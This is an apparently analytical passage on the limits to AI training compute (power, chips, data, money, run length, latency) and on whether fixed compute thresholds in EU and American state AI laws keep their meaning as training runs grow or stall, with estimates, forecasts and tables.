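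The 2024 forecast estimated that the best-supplied American company could use about 8 GW for a single training run in 2030. In its central estimate, US data centres would have 90 GW in total and uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW, of which the company could use about a quarter for the run. Developers' total capacity is growing faster than this implies. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and its internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only part of that capacity would be available for a single training run, because OpenAI also needs it to serve users and run experiments.

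Developers can expand the connections between sites more easily than the power supply, because they can lay more fibre and use many switches side by side. With one of the fastest network switches of 2024, exchanging the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model would have taken about five seconds per step, limiting a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 expanded links would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

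### Chips

In the central case of the 2024 forecast, a developer could put 100 million H100-equivalents into one run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million for all its work at the end of 2025, and that chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million worldwide by then. If OpenAI had put all its chips into one run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

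An AI chip combines processors, known as logic dies, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Advanced packaging joins the two with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A shortage of any component delays the finished chip.

Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones and PCs also use advanced logic, so AI companies can get more of it by outbidding other customers. Hardly anyone else buys the packaging or the memory, so getting more of either means expanding factories.

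That expansion has worked, but as each shortage has eased, another has appeared. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and memory then became scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the memory shortage is likely to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Advanced logic may become scarce next, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI will take a larger share of capacity.

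Despite the shortages, the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is within the range of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year that Epoch AI forecast in 2024, when it expected the number of chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and chips to get 44% faster each year.

Training compute has been growing faster than that, which is possible only while the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips. Suppose the two largest developers have 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the rate at which the industry can make chips.

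### Data

The data constraint follows from the Chinchilla scaling law. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens determines the size of the model, and the formula for training compute becomes:

largest run ≈ 6 × tokens × (tokens ÷ 20) = 0.3 × tokens^2

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. That is enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek has since used 33 trillion for its V4 model.

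Images and video could add as much data again, but nobody knows how much text an image is worth to a language model. Epoch AI's central guess is 22 tokens per image or second of video, within a range of 2 to 290. How much data developers would filter out and how many times a model can usefully train on the same text are similarly uncertain. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, a fiftyfold range in data becomes a more than thousandfold range in compute, which makes data the least certain of the constraints.

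The result also assumes that developers keep to the Chinchilla ratio, which they often don't. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 on about 670 tokens for each of its 49 billion active parameters. At that ratio, a run of only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP would use up all the text on the indexed web. To go beyond that figure, developers would have to change their methods, which they could do by training a larger model on the same text or by going over the text several times.

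Developers could also have models write new training data. In the 2024 forecast, Epoch AI considered how a developer might use an existing model to produce data for one trained with ten times as much compute. Having the existing model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer, but earlier research suggested that it improves the answers about as much as ten times more training compute would. The new model could then learn from those answers. Generating them would take about as much compute as the training itself, so the total would double.

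Using synthetic data to pretrain a frontier model was speculative in 2024, when no one had shown that it worked. Models trained mainly on other models' output can also deteriorate. The method is most promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Generating training data has taken large amounts of compute before. DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, as to train the system on them. If synthetic data works widely, developers can make up for a shortage of text by using more chips and power.

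### Money

A typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Information cites an estimate of up to $50 billion from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion. At that price, $1 trillion would buy enough capacity to do about 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Global capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

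No single developer spends close to that amount, but budgets are growing quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026 and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year. These budgets cover research and serving users as well as training.

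Developers can borrow to build more than they could pay for themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments repaying the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs, and demanded 8.5% on the rest.

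Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, but The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. The loans are good evidence for Epoch AI's view in the near term, especially since OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). But the loans depended on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, and even the richest companies are stretching their finances. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI found that, by the third quarter, five of the largest were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in.

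In the longer term, once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to dramatically accelerate the whole economy.

### How long a run can last

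A developer that can't get more chips could train for longer instead. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so a competitor that starts later can overtake a very long run.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best length for a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, while starting late lets the developer buy better ones. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g*, the amount of training is proportional to:

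e^(*g* × start date) × (deadline − start date)

A training run that must finish by a given date can do the most computation if it lasts 1/*g* years, where *g* is the annual rate of improvement. In 2022 the rate for chips was about 0.28, which gives 3.6 years. Improvements in algorithms shorten the best length considerably, because a developer largely fixes its training method at the start and can't easily benefit from later discoveries.

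Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer estimates. Algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and chips were improving 1.35-fold a year for the same money:

best length = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The uncertainty in those rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months. Somala, a researcher at the same organisation, has since found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. With that figure, the best length falls to 8 months.

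Growing budgets are another reason to wait, because a developer that starts later has more money for chips. When Sevilla and colleagues included budget growth, they calculated that the best length for a training run was 6.5 months. But a developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't have to wait for its budget to grow. In a case they added in May 2026, the best length for such a developer was 10.2 months.

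Developers may not make this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model against actual runs and challenged it. A reply to the post accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still predicted that a limit of about a year would roughly hold while chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. Competition to release models gives developers another reason to avoid very long runs, so the limit may hold even if the formula doesn't describe how they decide.

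Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. At that rate they would reach nine months around May 2027, although Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that if runs stopped getting longer, this growth would slow from 4.8-fold to about 3.2-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. The compute used in the largest run would then take two years to grow tenfold, instead of a year and a half. If growth slowed further to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, it would take two and a half years.

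A slowdown in technical progress would partly offset this effect. If algorithms stopped improving but chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the best length for a training run would rise to 3.3 years. Developers could then do nearly five times as much training with the same chips.

### What money and time can't change

Epoch AI calculated that a single run could reach between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030 if TSMC devoted all the capacity of its most advanced processes to AI chips. AI companies would have to outbid phone and computer makers for that capacity, and TSMC would need far more packaging and memory. Going further would require new factories. Enough money and a few years could remove these obstacles, as well as the shortage of power.

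The speed of light limits how many steps a training run can take. Sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre around the United States would need about 110 milliseconds to exchange gradients, so a 300-day run could have at most 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens and the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, that allows about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Latency inside a data centre imposes a similar limit, called the latency wall. Developers can raise both limits by using larger batches.

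Regulators can't count on any of these limits to keep training runs below 10^29 FLOP permanently. Power and chip shortages, the cost of hardware and the nine-month run length all depend on investment or on the pace of progress. Over a few years, though, construction times make the limits fairly predictable. A site that will provide 2 GW in 2028 has to be under construction in 2026, and satellites can photograph the work. Hyperion could do about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months at 40% utilisation. A much larger run in 2028 would probably require a developer to combine several sites.

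## How large are training runs today compared with the limits and the thresholds?

The largest training run that outsiders know of used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times the American states' threshold, but a fortieth of the size at which moving data between chips might start to reduce utilisation. Many leading models used less. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers have enough chips for much larger runs, so for now the size of a run depends mainly on how they choose to divide their compute.

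### How outsiders estimate training compute

Few developers publish how much compute their training runs use. Inflection AI did so for Inflection-2, which took 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from the number of parameters and the amount of data. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. For the Grok models from Elon Musk's company xAI, it combined the training time and available hardware with public statements by Musk and the company.

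When it has none of these details, Epoch AI works backward from a model's test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the amount of compute that matches the model's score on each test and takes the median. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method cannot easily distinguish a better training recipe from a bigger run, so it will tend to overestimate the compute used by unusually efficient developers.

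Even the more direct estimates are rough. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, gives its most confident figures a margin of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its speculative ones a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which includes both the European and the American thresholds. For example, Epoch AI's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a later Epoch AI article says its training probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. If OpenAI got a similar amount of compute per dollar, GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

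### The trend since 2023

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That is fivefold growth a year, the same rate that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models since 2020. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP.

The largest known run has hardly grown since then. Grok 4, which xAI released later in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still called it the largest known run in a summary that lists a July 2026 poll. If runs had grown fivefold a year from Grok 3, the largest would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Some developer may have done a larger run in secret, but none has announced one.

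Training compute has grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its rivals. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

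### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute needed to train Claude, Anthropic's family of models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. A model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP would have used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out almost four years earlier, a growth rate of about 1.5-fold a year.

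On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about how AI companies could slow their progress in step with safety research. He argued that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its internal research. According to 机器之心, he added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

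McCandlish tied the disclosure to the law. Anthropic had described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, although it can't see their figures. The statement therefore supports a policy Anthropic already wanted and makes its researchers look good. But the company knows its own figures, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them would help its competitors.

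The statement does not identify the models, and "most" could include many small ones, since Anthropic also sells cheaper models such as Haiku 5.5. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. He thought that Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less. The statement also does not cover unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include an internal model from November that scored well above every Claude model on the market.

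One larger training run is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but many of the Claude models released in 2026 would not need a transparency report there.

#### Outside estimates

Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at three times the threshold. He inferred their size from the price Anthropic charges, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run. This requires guesses about the company's profit margin and utilisation. With an assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the size then gives the training compute:

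650 billion active parameters × 120 tokens each: 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

450 billion active parameters × 60 tokens each: 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The first line is his original estimate, and the second is his revision after McCandlish's statement. He assumed lower utilisation to explain how a smaller model could have the same prices. We therefore can't tell from prices alone whether a model is above or below 10^26.

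Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading frontier models and would impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article gives no source for the 10^27 figure. That figure would fit the largest runs if they have doubled in size since Grok 4, but it is more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. As recently as September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

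The disclosure also helps estimate how many models the American laws cover. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. If other leading developers resemble Anthropic, the conservative figure is the most plausible.

### What counts as training compute

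Two people can honestly arrive at different training compute totals for the same model. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that his figures included reinforcement learning and other later training stages, but several other choices also affect the count.

#### Number format

Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A training run on 20,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation performs about 7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit or 1.4 × 10^26 in 8-bit. An outsider who knows all of this except the number format therefore can't tell whether the run crossed the American threshold. The gap is wider on Nvidia's new Rubin chips, where 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times faster by Nesov's figures.

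For a developer that knows its model and data, the number format does not change the total, because the same parameters and tokens require the same number of operations. 8-bit chips finish them sooner. Epoch AI does not adjust its figures for format, and California's definition counts integer and floating-point operations alike. Nesov could not tell which format Anthropic's figures were based on, and his revised estimate assumes 16-bit.

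#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it is trained on. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual six more. If the developer discards an attempt, only the two for generation apply. The usual formula, which counts only the six, doesn't fit this stage. The hardware formula can also mislead, because chips usually run at lower utilisation during generation than during training.

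These errors hardly mattered while the later stages took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Around September 2024, new methods made it worthwhile to use far more compute in those stages. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would raise it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute separately from its main total, whereas the American laws add the two together. A model's compute could therefore be below 10^26 in the database but above it under those laws.

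#### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. In distillation, they train the small model to imitate the large one. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 5 × 10^25. The small model is below the American threshold if the count covers only its own training, but far above it if the count includes the large model's training. Epoch AI raised this question about synthetic data but did not settle it.

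Counting the teacher's compute can count the same training run dozens of times, since one large model can teach dozens of small ones, but leaving it out understates the compute needed to produce a small model. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. The reports of McCandlish's statement include no such assurance about the 2026 models, and Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5.

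#### Continued training

A developer can also resume training an existing model and release the result under a new name. If the original run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the continuation another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. If only the continuation counted, the second release would be far below the threshold. California's law adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, and Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in its totals.

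Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining their models between releases. Several releases may therefore share one long run, which complicates a statement about "most models". Epoch AI's projections avoid this problem by counting runs instead of releases. For example, they count DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3.

### Runs, thresholds and limits on one scale

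| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^26 | Run, threshold or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.1 | EU threshold |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 10^26 | 1 | American states' threshold, and upper bound for most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 | Grok 4 (2025), the largest known run |
| 10^27 | 10 | Leading models, according to Sacks |
| 5 × 10^27 | 50 | What the data centre Colossus 2 could do in 100 days |
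| 2 × 10^28 | 200 | Utilisation starts to fall (2024 estimate) |
| 2 × 10^29 | 2,000 | Largest run likely to be feasible by 2030 (2024 forecast) |
| 3 × 10^30 | 30,000 | Utilisation starts to fall (with larger batches) |
| 2 × 10^31 | 200,000 | Latency wall (2024 estimate) |

The distance from 10^26 to 2 × 10^28 is a factor of 200. At fourfold annual growth, a developer would cover it in about 3.8 years:

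ln 200 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 3.8

Starting in December 2026, it would get there in autumn 2030. It would take 2.7 years from the size of Grok 4 and 2.2 years from Sacks's 10^27.

In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027. At fourfold annual growth, that would require a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Grok 3 was roughly on that path when it came out, but the largest known run is now ten times too small, and most Claude models are at least 50 times too small. Even if fourfold growth resumed immediately from the size of Grok 4, the largest runs would not reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP until mid-2029. They would take another 3.6 years to reach the later estimate of 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which allows for larger batches.

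### Limits or choices?

Developers could already do much larger training runs. Colossus 2 can perform 10^26 operations in about two days at 40% utilisation. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre a year earlier could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. That is more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about five weeks.

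OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Over the same period, the company went from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which used less training compute than the model before it. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Such experiments reduce the risk of wasting a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to an expensive run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

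Hardware has sometimes constrained individual runs. In remarks reproduced in *GPT 4.5*, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that OpenAI wanted the model to be another tenfold step up, but no single cluster had enough compute, so engineers had to spread the run over several. This worked, but OpenAI still chose a smaller run for GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes that choice to the high returns from reinforcement learning at the time. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

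Scarcity still affects how large developers make their training runs. Chips, power and money limit a developer's total compute, and every chip in a training run is unavailable for experiments and customers. But a developer can change this trade-off from one model to the next, unlike the delays that cause the latency wall.

Some developers may soon start larger training runs. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that runs would start growing again as the returns from reinforcement learning diminished, helped by the data centres built in the meantime. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027 to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in a month.

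## If training runs stop growing, does a fixed threshold keep its meaning?

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably cover more and more models even if the largest training runs stopped growing. A physical limit stops only the developers who have reached it, and others may be able to keep scaling up until they reach it too. A model above the threshold would still have been trained on a very large scale, but it might not be among the largest in the world. Whether that matters depends on whether regulators want the threshold to identify all very large models or only the largest ones.

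### Forecasts under continued growth

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly the number of models above fixed thresholds would grow if training compute kept growing. They started with all the compute available for AI and worked down to individual models. One forecast had this total growing 3.4-fold a year, while past data on training suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assumed developers would use 40% of the total to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving users and other work.

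They divided the training compute among models using the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the compute, and each tenfold step down in size took roughly a tenth as much as the step above. They also had to guess the largest run's share of the year's training compute, so in each of 1,000 simulations they drew it at random, mostly from between 5% and 50%.

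The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three counts are running totals at the end of each year. The last covers only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
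| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Cumulative totals rise even when developers release the same number of models every year, so the table exaggerates the contrast between fixed and relative thresholds. But the number of new models above 10^26 also grows, from 17 in 2026 to 34 in 2028 by the median figures. A relative threshold of one tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 new models in both years, because it rises with the largest run.

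Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their totals also aren't exact counts of regulated models, because the database omits some less prominent models and includes Chinese models whose developers may never offer them in Europe or the United States.

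Epoch AI made a similar forecast in 2025 but started from spending on the largest run. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and about 80 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, compared with 47 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. By 2030 the total reaches 235.

The counts so far fit the forecast better for the European threshold (10^25) than for the American one (10^26). A list that Epoch AI compiled around the middle of 2025 had 33 models above 10^25, almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 were listed above 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

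Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. If other leading developers are similar, the number of models above that size at the end of 2026 will be closer to 12, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, than to their median of 24. But Anthropic may be unusually efficient.

### Thresholds far below, near and above the limit

Suppose no developer can train a model with more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the 2024 estimate of where utilisation starts to fall. In reality, falling utilisation would slow growth rather than stop it.

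A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is far below that limit, so more developers will keep reaching it. Cheaper chips add to their number even if nobody's budget grows. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million, so a run of 10^26 would cost around $100 million at the same rate. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more chip performance each year, that cost will fall to $10 million in less than six years. Firms other than the richest could then reach the threshold. The American states reduce this problem by reserving the heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, but the EU has no such test.

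The largest possible run would exceed a threshold of 10^28 only twofold, so whether a model crossed it could depend on how the developer counted the compute used for synthetic data or for discarded attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers would also lose less by staying below the threshold to avoid the law. While the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a developer that does this falls further behind its rivals each year. Once growth stops, it can still use at least half as much compute as they do, and the gap no longer widens.

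The American threshold may already be in a similar position, although because of developers' own choices rather than a physical limit. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models. According to IT之家, he said that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on this number. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation, since it has asked for a lower threshold.

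If the threshold were 10^29, no model would cross it and the legal duties would never apply. It could still serve as an alarm, because crossing it would mean someone had found a way past the limit. A regulator could also end up with such a threshold by accident. Suppose it starts at a tenth of the largest run and the regulator raises it fourfold every year to match past growth. If the runs stop growing and the increases continue, the threshold will be above the largest run within 1.7 years.

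### How followers catch up

The following illustration uses invented groups of developers. The leaders' largest runs use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, mid-sized developers use a tenth of that and small developers a hundredth. All three groups grow fourfold a year until they reach the limit of 2 × 10^28. The time any group needs to reach a given size is:

years = ln(target size ÷ current size) ÷ ln 4

| Year | Leaders (FLOP) | Mid-sized developers (FLOP) | Small developers (FLOP) | One tenth of the largest run (FLOP) |
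|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^27 |
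| 7 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^27 |

The leaders reach the limit after 3.0 years, the mid-sized developers after 4.7 and the small developers after 6.4. The mid-sized developers cross the American threshold of 10^26 after 0.9 years and the small ones after 2.5, so both groups pass it before the leaders stop growing. If the limit were 3 × 10^30, the estimate that allows for larger batches, the leaders would take 6.6 years to reach it, but the other groups would still cross 10^26 on the same dates.

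A relative threshold works well while all three groups grow at the same rate. The mid-sized developers stay exactly at the threshold, and the small developers stay a factor of ten below it. When the leaders stop growing, the threshold stops at 2 × 10^27. The mid-sized developers immediately exceed it, and the small developers do so after 4.7 years. From then on, the relative threshold covers every group, as the fixed threshold does.

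Training runs may grow more slowly than fourfold a year. If they only doubled every year, each of these intervals would be twice as long, and the small developers would cross 10^26 after five years. The leaders may also stop much earlier than in the table, since the largest known run has hardly grown since February 2025. If the leaders now stayed at 3 × 10^26 while the others kept growing fourfold a year, the mid-sized developers would catch up in 1.7 years and the small ones in 3.3, so both groups would still cross a threshold of 10^26.

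The gaps between the groups are realistic. DeepSeek-V4, whose pretraining took just under 10^25 FLOP, would fall between the mid-sized and small developers, and Grok 4 used about 50 times as much. Gaps in ability can be much smaller when measured in time. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

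### Would the limit hold followers back too?

The table applies the same limit on training run size to every developer. Latency comes closest to being such a limit, because a richer company can't get past it by buying more chips. The leaders' training runs would stop growing while other developers caught up.

Catching up would still take a lot of money. At the price of Colossus 2, enough hardware to do 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $180 billion. By the time the small developers are due to reach the limit, 6.4 years later, that capacity would cost around $15 billion if chips kept improving at the recent rate. Some of these developers would probably never reach the limit, but they could stop at a hundredth of it and still be above 10^26 FLOP.

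Shortages of chips or power can affect all developers at once. Suppose such a shortage stops every group's training runs from growing in year 3. The leaders stay at 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, the mid-sized developers at a tenth of that and the small developers at a hundredth. The relative threshold still excludes the small developers, but the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers them because they crossed it half a year earlier. The fixed threshold would keep separating the groups only if the shortage began within the first year.

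Kumar and Manning's method gives a similar result for the number of models. Suppose latency kept the largest run at a constant size while the total compute for training continued to grow fourfold a year. If developers kept using 90% of that compute to train models within a factor of ten of the largest, the number of such models would also grow fourfold a year, from 15 to 60 and then to 240. If a chip shortage also stopped total compute from growing, the number would stay at about 15. The first calculation is an upper bound, because developers who couldn't make their runs larger would probably use much of the extra compute to run experiments and serve customers instead of training dozens of similar models.

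A shortage could even widen the gaps between companies, since the leaders can outbid everyone else for scarce chips. But smaller companies have caught up in a tight market before. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

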